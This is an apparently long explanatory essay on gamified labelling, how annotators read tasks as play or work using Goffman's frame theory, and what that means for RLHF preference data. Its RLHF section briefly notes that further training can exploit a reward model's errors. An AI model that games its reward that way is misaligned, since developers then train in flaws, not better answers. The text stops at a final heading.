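# Gamified labelling, how annotators read their tasks, and the quality of human feedback data

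## Labelling work, games that produce labels, and human feedback

Data annotation, or labelling, means attaching information to examples so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. An annotator may draw a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph, mark the verbs in a sentence, or pick the better of two answers from a chatbot. Krohmann, Rank and colleagues note in *Quest for quality* (2025), a review of 56 articles on gamified annotation, that the tasks are often repetitive and that annotators who lose interest make careless mistakes. One remedy is gamification, which adds points, badges, timers or leaderboards to the task. Another is to build a complete game whose players produce labels as they play.

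Either remedy may change how people see the task. Someone who labels pictures for a wage knows it is a job, while someone who does much the same thing on a phone for points may see it as a way to pass ten minutes. Any difference between their labels matters more now that developers train language models on people's preferences, because there is no answer key to reveal it.

### Four ways to get labels from a crowd

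The simplest arrangement is the paid microtask. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) describes Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where "requesters" post small jobs and "workers" do them. Each job usually takes a few minutes and pays a few cents. To build ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures, researchers pulled candidate images from search engines, and Turk workers confirmed what each one showed.

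Researchers also buy preference judgements this way. For the human evaluation in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), Turk workers earned one cent per comparison. They saw a user's question and two AI answers, and chose the answer that better fitted a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071), which gave helpfulness and verbosity equal weight. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority choice won. At that rate of pay, workers may not have thought about the vector for long.

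A gamified microtask is a paid task with game elements added. Kovashka and colleagues give the example of "Bubbles", in which paid Turk workers had to uncover only a few small circles of a blurred picture and tell which of two categories it belonged to. The researchers learned which parts of the picture people needed to see.

A game with a purpose produces labels as a by-product of play. The best-known example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture, name what is in it without seeing each other's answers, and score when their words match. A science game is a game with a purpose whose play contributes to a research project. In EyeWire, for example, an online community of players traces neurons through images of the brain. Producing labels this way still costs money, since professional engineers have to build and maintain a game like EyeWire.

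### One label, from the screen to the training set

A preference label records which of two or more outputs an annotator chose. HelpSteer, a series of open datasets from NVIDIA, offers the best public view of how these labels are made. An annotator reads guidelines, then a conversation and two replies, and records which reply is better and by how much.

The annotators also gave reasons for their choices, and NVIDIA's researchers had a language model sort them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, while 90.1% mentioned factors close to the ones in the guidelines. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to look at substance had worked. It may have, but annotators who were just told to care about substance have good reason to write about it, whatever actually influenced their choice.

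For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently judged each pair of replies. The researchers discarded a pair if anyone had marked both replies as invalid. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three scores closest together and rounded the result to a whole number. For example, if the scale runs from 1 (reply A far better) to 5 (reply B far better) and five annotators give 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, the closest three are 5, 4 and 4. Their average of 4.33 rounds to 4, so the pair enters the dataset as a win for B, and the final score doesn't reflect the two people who preferred A. If those two had understood the task differently from the others, discarding their scores would remove that understanding from the data, but the same procedure would confirm it if most of the group had shared it.

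Commercial collection follows the same outline at a larger scale. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the developer and a data vendor first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and the developer can expect to discard much of the early data. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract of this kind costs around $500,000.

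### How RLHF uses preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that most people can tell the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. Developers first take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then collect preference labels on pairs of model outputs and use them to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to any answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model is imperfect and further training can exploit its errors instead of improving the answers.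 Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model but needs the same labels.

Getting from choices to numbers takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the common model of preference data:

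P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Liu and colleagues use a real pair from PRISM, a public preference dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 1/1.22 is about 0.82, so the predicted share of annotators who would choose the Ramaphosa answer is about 82%. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

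Training starts from the known choices and adjusts the unknown scores to make those choices as probable as possible. A label that contradicts the current prediction moves the scores further than one that confirms it. With the numbers above, the push on the difference between the scores would be 0.82 for a vote for Zuma and 0.18 for a vote for Ramaphosa, so the less expected vote would have about four and a half times the effect at that moment.

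The formula has no term for who made the choice, how closely they read, or what they thought they were doing, so a hurried click to beat a timer counts the same in the sum as a considered judgment.

### What makes a label good

Krohmann and colleagues define annotation quality as "fitness for use". That is sensible, but it covers two rather different things.

Whether a photograph shows a violin is a question with a right answer, even though telling a violin from a viola may take an expert. The quality of such labels is their accuracy, the share that match the truth. A preference often has no truth to match, because two careful people can disagree about which of two poems is better without either being mistaken. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the one beside it, so both may be wrong. A good preference label might be one that reports what the annotator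 honestly prefers, what the annotator would prefer after more thought, or what the developer's guidelines call for. Someone playing quickly for fun could meet the first standard by giving an honest first impression and still fail the other two.

Annotation projects have two standard ways of checking labels, and both work better for facts than for preferences. One is the check item, or gold question, a task with a known answer that the requester mixes in with the real ones to test whether the annotator is attentive and competent. Someone, often an expert, has to prepare the known answers. Kovashka and colleagues add that a check item has to be hard enough that workers do not spot it, but not so hard that failing it reveals nothing about their motivation. For preferences, a developer can safely build check items only from pairs in which one response is clearly better, such as a correct answer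 and gibberish. These items catch people who are not reading, but they cannot show how well someone judges a close pair.

The alternative is to give the same item to several people and measure how far they agree. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. NVIDIA's researchers report in *HelpSteer2* (2024) that agreement started low and that kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines. But they also kept only the three most similar judgments out of up to five, and their vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest, so some of the improvement comes from discarding disagreement.

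High agreement can also come from a shared shortcut. If everyone picks the longer answer without reading it, kappa will be high, and Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known faults of preference data. Low agreement may reflect carelessness or honest differences of taste. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no agreement statistics.

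### Human preference data in 2026

Developers now have other sources of training signal. One is AI feedback, in which a model does the judging, sometimes against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, attribute the shift largely to scale, since human annotators cannot keep up with the amount of data developers want. Another source is automatically checkable rewards, where a program rather than an annotator tests whether a sum is right or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g.

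People still provide feedback, though. Anthropic's current notice on model training describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to a prompt, and mentions human ratings alongside Constitutional AI. In an undated Business Insider report, *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code*, two contractors on a project to improve Anthropic's coding tool said they were paid $280 per task. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, but that nobody has published the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest ones. Many newer teams buy no human labels and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. If that reward model learned from human choices, the feedback still depends on the people who made them. Human preferences probably matter most where no program can check the answer, as with tone or tact, but this is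 an inference that the companies have not confirmed.

They disclose even less about how they collect the labels. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 and found an average of about 41. The average was 58 the year before, but more than half of the criteria were new, so the two figures are not directly comparable. On the 34 criteria about what goes into a model, including its data, the average was 9.2. Two of these criteria cover the instructions annotators receive and the conditions they work under. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's file on Claude 4, gives zero for both, though it records that paid workers do "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), on the later Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material but does not state whether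 people or models made the choices. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

An outsider therefore cannot look up whether the people who supplied a leading model's preference data saw a timer, a score or a leaderboard. At least one company, Rapidata, does gather preferences inside games and mobile apps.

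### The question, and four things that change together

An annotator comparing two answers, A and B, may understand the task as a game (a game reading) or as a job to be done for someone (a work reading). The sociologist Erving Goffman called such an understanding a frame. The question is whether the annotator's probability of choosing A differs between the two readings when everything else is the same and, if so, whether the difference is large and regular enough to alter a reward model.

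It is hard to add game elements to a labelling task while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a company runs a plain paid comparison task, then starts giving points for matching the majority, posting a weekly leaderboard and paying a prize to the top ten. Some annotators may now see the job as a game. The scoring rewards matching other people, so annotators gain by guessing what others will choose. The reward now includes a prize and a public rank on top of the wage. Over the following weeks, the pool of annotators also changes, as those who enjoy competing stay and others leave. Self-selection of this sort can heavily skew who takes part. Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of annotators for OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset which more than 13,000 volunteers built, identified as male, with a median age of 26.

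If the company's labels look different, any of the four could be the cause. How a worker reads the task is the hardest to observe, because the design does not determine it. A bored worker can treat a plain task as a game, and a worker on a platform full of badges may think only about the pay. Existing research seldom separates the four. Most of the articles that Krohmann and colleagues reviewed present one working system each, and the systems differ in game elements, tasks and annotators all at once.

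## How people settle whether an activity is play or work

Anthropologists and sociologists have long studied how people work out what kind of activity they are doing, which is the hardest part of labelling to observe. Researchers who apply this work to games usually start from Erving Goffman, who took the word "frame" from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson.

### Bateson and the signal "this is play"

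Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, recounts watching two young monkeys play at a San Francisco zoo in January 1952. Their movements were similar to those of a fight but not the same. A human onlooker could see that it was not a fight, and the monkeys evidently knew it too. Bateson reasoned that they must be exchanging signals that amounted to "this is play". Such a signal changes the meaning of the actions around it, so that a playful nip stands for a bite but does not mean what a bite would mean.

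Bateson called the resulting understanding a psychological frame and thought that it broke down easily. In the Andaman Islands, for example, two sides made peace by letting each other strike ceremonial blows, but if someone mistook a ceremonial blow for a real one, the ceremony turned into a battle. Other activities, such as hazing, depend on the newcomer continuing to wonder whether they are play. Bateson also held that people can be in a frame without being conscious of it, which makes it hard to learn about frames by asking people.

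### Keying and fabrication

Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974) applied the idea to social life in general. People in any situation face the question "What is it that's going on here?" They seldom ask it aloud, but their behaviour shows what answer they have assumed. The most basic answers are primary frameworks, which give meaning to events that would otherwise have none. People apply a natural framework when they think nobody intended the event, and a social one when they think somebody did it on purpose. If the police attribute a death to a heart attack and a detective suspects murder, they disagree about which kind applies.

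People can also transform an activity that already has a meaning. Goffman calls this keying. In his definition, as given in Davis and Gamson's *Review Symposium* (1975), participants turn a meaningful activity into "something patterned on this activity" that they see as quite different. For example, a play-fight is a keying of a fight. In *The Pretence Awareness Contexts and Oscillating Nature of Coaching Frames*, Harrop, Gibbs and Carter (2013) often saw players key a shooting game as hide-and-seek, or as a practice round for beginners, without changing the software.

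Everyone who takes part in a keying knows about it, whereas in a fabrication some people deliberately give others a false belief about what is going on. Goffman called a fabrication benign if it does no real harm to the people deceived, as with a practical joke, and exploitative if it serves the private interests of the deceivers, as with a confidence trick. Bluffing at poker is not a fabrication, because everyone at the table knows that bluffing is part of the game.

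Adding a leaderboard to a paid labelling task is an attempt to key work as a game. If the annotators know that their choices will train a chatbot, nobody is misled. But if the owner of a phone game led players to believe that their choices affected only their score, while selling those choices as training data, that would be a fabrication, and probably an exploitative one. The players might answer honestly but misunderstand what they were being asked.

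Keyings can fail without deceit. Davis and Gamson point out that people may be unsure which frame applies, apply the wrong one, or openly disagree. All three can happen in labelling. An annotator may be unable to tell whether a pair of replies is a real task or a check item, or may mistake real tasks for a practice round. Another may pick the funnier reply every time because the task seems meant to be fun, only for the requester to reject the work as careless.

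### Several frames at once

People can switch frames during a session. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine studied tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons in *Shared Fantasy* (1983), and Harrop and colleagues summarise the three levels he found. Someone at the table is a person with an ordinary life, a player who knows the rules, and a character who knows only what an orc or a wizard would know. Players moved between these levels quickly. One might begin a sentence in mock-medieval speech, break off to ask where the characters were, and then return to mock-medieval speech to finish it.

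An annotator could do the same. Within ten minutes she might answer honestly, notice that she is two places off the top of the leaderboard and start to hurry, then remember that the work pays badly and hurry for that reason. Neither "a game" nor "work" would accurately describe her whole session, but a single question at the end would force her to choose one.

*The Game Frame* (Deterding, 2009) applies Goffman's theory of frames to video games. In Deterding's account, people maintain a frame through what they attend to, how they interpret it and how they act on it, and each of these corrects the others. Players in the video game frame treat the activity as voluntary, absorbing, worth doing for its own sake and free of consequences. Deterding also argues that frames do not require people to be in the same room, so the theory can cover someone labelling alone at a screen.

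His account includes "upkeying", in which people lay a further frame, such as work, testing or scientific research, on top of a game. A science game such as Quantum Dreams is a game with research laid on top, whereas a gamified microtask is paid work with a game laid on top. The two could look nearly identical on screen, but if people don't find the top layer convincing, players of the science game are left with a game and annotators with a paid job.

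This also complicates the usual definition of gamification as the use of game elements in a non-game context. In *Rethinking Gamification*, Fuchs, Fizek and colleagues present Thibault Philippette's objection that the line between game and non-game is arbitrary. If Goffman is right, participants draw that line themselves and may draw it where the designer did not expect.

### Why points do not settle the matter

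A points display may prompt people to see a task as a game, because they have seen similar displays in games. But they have also seen points in exams, loyalty schemes and performance reviews, so they have to use the rest of the situation to decide what these points are for. In *Gamification Does Not Belong at a University*, Palmquist and Linderoth (2020) call gamification a "designed frame" laid over an existing activity, and stress that the outcome depends on the users.

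A technical university added missions, levels and a shop to a nine-week mechatronics course with 84 students. Students earned experience points for tasks such as opening an article. Each new level brought coins to spend on extended deadlines or one of ten T-shirts. A reasonable final level was between 8 and 12. By mistake, nobody had switched on a delay that would have stopped students from collecting points repeatedly for the same link. Within two days of the start, some students had written a script that opened the link about 20 times a second. One student's version was five or six lines long. The four main users of the script reached levels between 1,417 and 9,073.

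The university treated this as cheating. It reset all 84 students to level 1 and referred the case to its disciplinary committee. Months later the committee dropped the charges because it could not establish whether the students had known that the game activities counted towards their grades. Teachers had announced this only after the script had run. Staff at the studio that designed the system took it as a prank. They voted on the name of a special badge for the culprits and discussed offering them summer jobs.

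The students described their actions as a protest. One scripter thought the design resembled addictive mobile games and had no place at a university. Several students objected to the sale of extended deadlines, because the university gave extra time to people with special needs. Palmquist and Linderoth classify the students' frame as resistance, but the same students also described a contest to build the fastest script and win the T-shirts, and one called it "a game we found way more exciting than the original". They spoke after teachers had reported the script as suspected cheating, so they had a reason to emphasise the protest. The researchers interviewed only two of the four main users, and Palmquist worked for the gamification company.

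Still, it seems clear that the points did get these students to play. They played a different game from the one the designers intended, and it ruined the data. According to the system's records, one student had earned almost 140 million experience points, mostly for "reading", which was so implausible that the problem came to light quickly. An annotator who plays a private game at an ordinary pace, such as always picking the left-hand reply to see whether anyone notices, would leave a much less suspicious record.

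### What happens when employees do not accept the game

The game frame that Deterding describes is voluntary, but an employer can make a game compulsory. Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, tested the effects of doing so at a start-up that sold discount deals from local businesses. They emailed 448 salespeople about an 18-day experiment, according to Knowledge at Wharton, their school's business journal. *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*, a summary in strategy+business, reports that 242 employees were in the study.

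One group of employees played a custom basketball-themed sales game made by professional designers. A sale to a customer who had already shown interest was a "layup", and a sale from a cold call was a "jump shot" worth more points. Large screens showed the teams' standings, and the winning team got champagne. A second group had only a leaderboard on a big screen, and the remaining employees had neither. This design is better than most because the leaderboard group makes it possible to separate the effect of the full game from that of a public ranking.

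Consent, meaning how far employees embraced the game, mattered most. Employees who embraced it felt better about their work, and the rest felt worse. One unconvinced sales representative said, "Our goals are not a game". Winning made little difference to anyone's attitude. Embracing the game did not lead to more sales, but performance fell slightly among those who rejected it.

The experiment cannot quite establish that the same game helps people who accept it and harms people who don't, because the researchers did not assign consent. They assigned the game and then measured consent among the employees who had it, according to Rothbard's 2012 abstract of *Mandatory Fun*. Someone who already disliked the job, or was about to have a bad month, might have rejected the game for that reason. The analysis adjusted for each employee's manager, time at the company and habit of playing games outside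 work, which accounts for only some of the other possible explanations.

A follow-up with about 150 students came closer to changing consent directly. Each student chose between a farming theme and an "orcs vs. wizards" theme for a game, and the researchers then gave some of them the theme they had not chosen. The rules and goals were the same in both versions. Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton that the students who didn't get their choice disengaged and reported paying less attention. Disappointment may explain this just as well as a change in how they saw the activity.

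Neither study involved labelling. A small fall in sales may be a poor guide to how much label quality would suffer, because carelessness may keep a salesperson from closing a deal, but an annotator can still complete a task carelessly.

### One question, three readings

Suppose an annotator sees a user's question about removing red wine from a wool jumper, two chatbot replies, and the words "Which is better?" Reply A recommends, in three plain sentences, blotting the stain and using cold water and a wool detergent. Reply B is a full page long, with headings and a cheerful tone, and its sixth step recommends bleach, which ruins wool. The annotator might see the task as a game, as work, or as research, meaning a contribution to somebody's study.

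| | Game reading | Work reading | Research reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Better" | The reply that scores or, with no score, appeals at once | The reply that the client or the guidelines would favour | The reply that the annotator honestly thinks is better |
| Speed | Part of the fun, or a sign of skill | More money per hour, if pay is per item | A risk to the quality of the data |
| A mistake | A lost point, forgotten in the next round | A rejected task, or no more work | An error in somebody's findings |

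These are guesses about typical annotators, but they lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. Imagine an experiment in which everyone sees the same pairs and earns the same amount per item, with no points and no timer. Only the introduction differs. It describes the task as a quick game, a job for a client or a university study, and chance decides who sees which version. If the readings work as the table suggests, then:

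- People in the game group will choose the bleach reply more often than people in the other two groups, because the flaw is visible only to someone who reads to the end.
- They will also decide faster than the research group, although nothing on the screen rewards speed.
- After a message that they got a check item wrong, people in the job group will slow down on the next pair more than people in the game group.
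- If the instructions include a rule that goes against most people's taste, such as "prefer the less friendly reply", the job group will follow it most often. The research group will be more inclined to give their own opinion.

The prediction about the unpopular rule is useful because careful reading alone would not produce it. It also describes a case in which a developer who wants to know what people like would do worse if annotators read the task as work than if they read it in either of the other ways.

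A test of the bleach prediction would need a fair number of people. Suppose 30% of the job group and 40% of the game group choose the bleach reply (the figures are invented). For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of annotators needed in each group, with one judgment from each, is roughly

n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 353

The terms in brackets measure how much the choices would vary by chance, and 0.10 is the gap between the groups. If a study of that size or larger found no gap, or a gap in the other direction, that would be evidence against the prediction.

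### Can frames explain any result?

A sceptic will say that the theory would have fit the opposite results just as well. If the game group had chosen the bleach reply less often, one could say that the game absorbed them and that they enjoyed hunting for flaws. If researchers infer the frame from the behaviour and then use it to explain that same behaviour, they have explained nothing.

Two reviewers of Goffman in 1975 had related doubts. William Gamson called frame analysis a "sociological art form" that only certain talented people could perform, as quoted in ReStore's *Debates in Frame Analysis*. Murray Davis found Goffman sometimes unclear about whether a frame organises a person's experience of events or the events themselves. Research on labelling needs to avoid that ambiguity. If "game frame" can mean either the annotator's understanding of the task or the badges on the screen, researchers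 can't ask whether one leads to the other.

This objection also applies to the scripting case, because the researchers worked out everyone's frame after the incident, from chat logs and interviews. Palmquist and Linderoth offer their findings only as a source of hypotheses.

The best answer is to change the frame on purpose and measure it separately from the labels. Researchers may be able to change it, since *Play and Productivity* (2022) describes playfulness as partly a stable trait and partly a state of mind "strongly influenced by context". An introduction to the task can alter the context, and random assignment spreads naturally playful people evenly across the groups. After the labelling, the researchers ask everyone what they took the activity to be, and write down their own predictions before looking at the annotators' choices. The psychologist Andreas Lieberoth has run a roughly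 similar experiment.

Measuring how annotators read the task separately from which replies they choose makes it possible to show that the theory is wrong. If the introduction changes what people say they were doing but not which replies they choose, their reading does not affect their choices in that task. If it changes their choices but not their reported reading, something else in the wording is probably responsible. For example, annotators may take the word "game" to mean that nobody will check their answers. If neither changes, the introduction did not work, and the experiment provides little evidence about frames.

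An introduction that only partly works makes a real effect much harder to find. In the example above, suppose half of the game group ignore the introduction and choose as the job group does. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to five, and the number of annotators needed in each group rises from about 350 to almost 1,400. A small study that finds no difference could easily have missed one. Dropping the people who ignored the introduction, or grouping annotators by how they say they saw the task, would not help, because people who see the task as a game may differ in other ways from those who don't. Mollick and Rothbard's measure of consent has the same weakness.

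Researchers who ask people how they read an activity should start with an open question, because "Did this feel like a game?" suggests an answer. Short questions at random moments would catch some of the switching that Fine observed, but would also interrupt it. People also have to make sense of the experiment itself, and volunteers for a university study may see the task as research throughout, whatever the introduction calls it.

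## What players of a science game understood, and how paid labelling differs

Students in a Danish classroom heard a talk about the physics behind a game, then played it for 15 minutes. Afterwards, they often answered questions about the physics in game terms. *Play or Science?* (Lieberoth, Pedersen and Sherson, 2015) treats this as a case of the same players having two competing frames.

The game is Quantum Dreams, made by a group at Aarhus University that wants to build a quantum computer out of very cold atoms. The atoms sit in a lattice of laser light, and physicists have to move single atoms with a focused beam called an optical tweezer. An atom moved too abruptly sloshes like coffee in a cup, which causes errors in the calculation.

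Quantum Dreams turns this problem into a game resembling Guitar Hero. The player steers a small flying robot, which stands for the tweezer. The robot picks up a glowing yellow substance, which shows where the atom is likely to be, and carries it to a target. The player gains more seconds when more of the substance lands in the target, and the game ends when the timer runs out. Each run gives the physicists a route that might also work with the real laser.

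### A physics question after a quarter of an hour of play

The 38 students were all male and aged 14 to 22, and 30 of them played video games for at least ten hours a week. Their average interest in physics was 3.74 out of 5. The test took place during an ordinary double science lesson at their vocational school. The researchers told the students they would be testing a nearly finished game, and explained its scientific purpose and the physics behind it.

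After playing, the students filled in a paper survey. The first page showed a picture of the screen with numbered elements, including the robot, the target, the yellow substance and the timer. The students had to name the physics phenomenon each represented. Those who had forgotten the term were to use their own words, and those who remembered nothing were to leave the box empty.

While looking through the sheets, the researchers noticed that many answers were about the game. So they began with two categories, science and game, and read all the answers to see whether they needed more. For the robot, "an optical tweezer" would be a science answer and "my character" would be a game answer. Some answers, such as "guy who follows the mouse" and "helper", fitted neither category, and the researchers called these conceptual. They then counted each student's attempts, answers in each category, correct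 physics answers and correct answers of any kind.

Seventeen students gave at least one science answer, 22 gave at least one game answer and 11 gave at least one conceptual answer. Many students gave more than one kind. Another 11 left every box blank. One student wrote entirely in gamer slang that the researchers could not understand. On average, students got 2.33 answers right in some sense, but only 1.35 right as physics.

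Of the 27 students who wrote anything, ten gave no science answer, although the question asked for physics and they had heard the explanation earlier in the same class. Lieberoth and colleagues suggest that the school setting and the talk first led students to see the activity as education or science, that the game-like screen then led them to see it as a game, and that some did not shift back.

They may be right, but the answer sheets would look much the same if students had simply forgotten the terms. A student who couldn't remember "optical tweezer" and wrote "the robot that carries the stuff" was following the instructions. The timer has no obvious counterpart in the physics, so it made sense to give a game answer for it. The researchers call their coding rough and admit that conceptual and game answers overlap. No comparison class heard the talk and then did something else for 15 minutes,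 so nobody knows how much physics the students would have remembered without the game.

A second question about each element, "What does this stand for in the laboratory?", would have helped. A student who first wrote "robot" but then answered "laser" knew the physics and had been thinking about the game. A student who still had no answer had probably forgotten the physics or never learned it.

### Did switching between frames help?

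Of the 27 students who answered, 11 used only one category and 16 used more than one. If every student's answers fell into at least one of the three categories, the counts imply that nine students used two categories and seven used all three.

The researchers compared the two groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The switchers attempted significantly more answers and got significantly more right overall, but the groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct physics answers.

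In the paper's abstract, the researchers instead credit switching with "the largest number of correct science interpretations". Their results support only the weaker claim that students who mixed game and physics answers did not do detectably worse at the physics.

Even the difference in total correct answers may arise only because some students filled in more boxes. Suppose, using invented figures, that each answer a student writes has a 50% chance of being a game answer, a 30% chance of being a science answer and a 20% chance of being conceptual. A student who fills in one box will keep to one category. With two boxes, the chance of keeping to one category is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and with five it is only about 0.03. Students who fill in more boxes will therefore mostly be counted as switchers, and they will also have more correct answers because they made more attempts, even if switching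 helped no one. A fairer comparison would use the share of answers that were correct, or include only students who filled in the same number of boxes.

The lack of a difference in physics answers is also weak evidence. With groups of 11 and 16, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. The standard deviation for correct physics answers was 1.12, so the groups would have had to differ by roughly 1.2 answers, almost as much as the overall average of 1.35. Switching could have helped or harmed the students' physics quite a lot without the study detecting it.

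### Autonomy and correct physics answers

The rest of the survey asked how much the students had enjoyed the game, how useful and how skilled they felt, and how much autonomy they had, meaning choice and flexibility in what they did. Autonomy correlated with the proportion of a student's answers that were correct as physics (r = .61, where 1 is a perfect positive straight-line relationship and 0 is no straight-line relationship). If this figure is based on the 27 students who answered, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .30 to .80.

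Lieberoth and colleagues suggest that some students felt free to choose between frames and went straight for the science. A correlation this strong is unlikely to be chance, even though the researchers had searched a table of correlations for interesting ones. But it could have other explanations. The students answered the autonomy questions after the physics page, so those who had just filled in the boxes easily may have felt more in control. Interest in physics also correlated strongly with autonomy (r = .68), and a lesson about something you like probably feels more like your own choice. The researchers do not report how autonomy was related to switching itself, which their interpretation depends on.

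They acknowledge most of these limits. They call the work "an accidental study" that grew out of a usability test, say they fixed no hypotheses in advance, and offer the findings as illustrations.

### A player can misunderstand the game and still play well

The survey measured how students explained the game, not how well they played it, so nobody knows whether the students who gave only game answers moved the atom worse than the others.

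Misunderstanding the science might not matter much, because the game calculates the score from simulated physics. A player who only wants more seconds on the timer still has to move the atom gently. A player who thinks the robot is carrying jelly could still find an excellent route.

The same group's earlier game, Quantum Moves, gives mixed evidence about whether understanding matters. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (Lieberoth, Pedersen and colleagues, 2015) describes two of the game's best players as an accountant and a taxi driver. But it also reports that people who came to the game through an interest in physics were more likely to become skilled and committed players. Those people may have understood the problem better or simply practised more.

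Quantum Moves also shows the value of an objective score. In 2016 the journal Nature published a study in which the game's players outperformed a computer algorithm. A researcher from outside the team later found an error in the team's code, and Nature retracted the study in July 2020 at the team's request, according to an editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (2020) concludes that the team implemented its algorithm incorrectly and that even basic algorithms easily beat all the players. Outsiders could establish this because anyone with the equations can calculate how good a route is, whereas no calculation can show whether an annotator was right to prefer one chatbot reply to another.

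A misunderstanding could do more harm in preference labelling than in Quantum Dreams. The physicists built their purpose into the game's score, so players serve it even if they aren't thinking about it. A developer who wants annotators to reward accuracy over charm can say so in the guidelines, but this affects the labels only if annotators remember the instruction and follow it.

### Foldit's score and the laboratory

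In Foldit, a science game released in 2008, players work with proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Players pull and twist a model of the chain on screen, looking for the shape with the lowest energy, and the game scores their attempts. Researchers then examine the best ones and can test some of them physically by making them in a laboratory.

In one project, players designed proteins from scratch and, according to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, produced more than ten million models. Foldit's developers tested 146 of the top designs in the laboratory and found that 56 folded well. They worked out the detailed structures of four of these, which closely matched the players' models. The other 90 designs, about 62% of those tested, had looked good enough to select but did not pass, and the developers could not have distinguished them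 from the 56 so reliably without the laboratory work.

Laboratory experiments can sometimes also show whether a player's idea was right. *Drugit* describes a mode of Foldit in which players design small, drug-like molecules. Over ten rounds, they proposed several thousand molecules meant to attach to a protein called VHL. Computer checks and a panel of experts narrowed the list, and chemists made and tested selected candidates. One showed signs of binding, and its crystal structure showed that it attached to the protein as the player had intended. This tests a player's understanding much better than asking what the robot stands for, although it is one success out of thousands of proposals.

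People can also work very carefully while playing an explicit game. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a competition in which trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs each built a model of the same protein from experimental data. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate model, once the organisers had left out the disordered parts of the protein. This result from one protein and one team of enthusiasts does not show that games make people careful in general, but it counts against the idea that people who see a task as a game must be careless.

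Preference labels are never tested in these ways. A developer can check whether a reward model predicts further human choices, but if the people making those choices misread the task in the same way as the original annotators, the model will still pass.

### Labelling proteins inside a space game

Foldit players build things, but players of Project Discovery, another science game, label pictures, which is closer to what annotators do. CCP Games added Project Discovery to EVE Online, its multiplayer game set in space, in March 2016. Between battles or plot developments, players could open the mini-game and classify where a protein was in images of human cells. The images came from the Human Protein Atlas, a public research database. Sullivan, Winsnes and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning is combined with massive-scale citizen science*, report that 322,006 players took part over a year.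 The researchers combined the players' classifications with machine learning on the same kind of images.

Players saw the pictures as pieces of "Drifter DNA", part of the game's story, according to Stanford Medicine's *massive online space game refines protein localization* (2018). CCP Games' *IT'S SCIENCE! EVE Online Players Contribute to Human Protein Atlas* (2016) openly announced the project as real research, and KTH's *Mapping of cells and proteins improved with help of gamers and AI* reports that the lead scientist, Emma Lundberg, appeared in the mini-game as an avatar. In Goffman's terms, this is a keying for players who knew about the research. A player who ignored the announcements could have sorted the pictures for weeks as alien DNA without knowing that the research was real.

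Such a mistake might do no harm in this task, because a player can correctly match the pattern that shows whether a protein is in the nucleus under either description. But if the mini-game had shown two replies to a worried patient and asked which one a starship's doctor should send, players might well have chosen the reply that best suited a starship. A hospital that trained a chatbot on their answers would then have trained it to write replies suited to a fictional setting rather than to real patients.

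Project Discovery also offered rewards, including a special in-game currency. Szantner, one of the organisers, said in Alphr's *How EVE Online's Project Discovery wrangled half a million players* that many players did not spend it, and concluded that their strongest motive was to help science. Unspent currency is useful evidence because it reflects what players did, not just what they said. But they may have found nothing worth buying or forgotten they had it, and an organiser has reason to prefer the more flattering explanation. The organisers could have removed the currency for a random half of the players to see how many carried on labelling.

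### What players say about rank and accuracy

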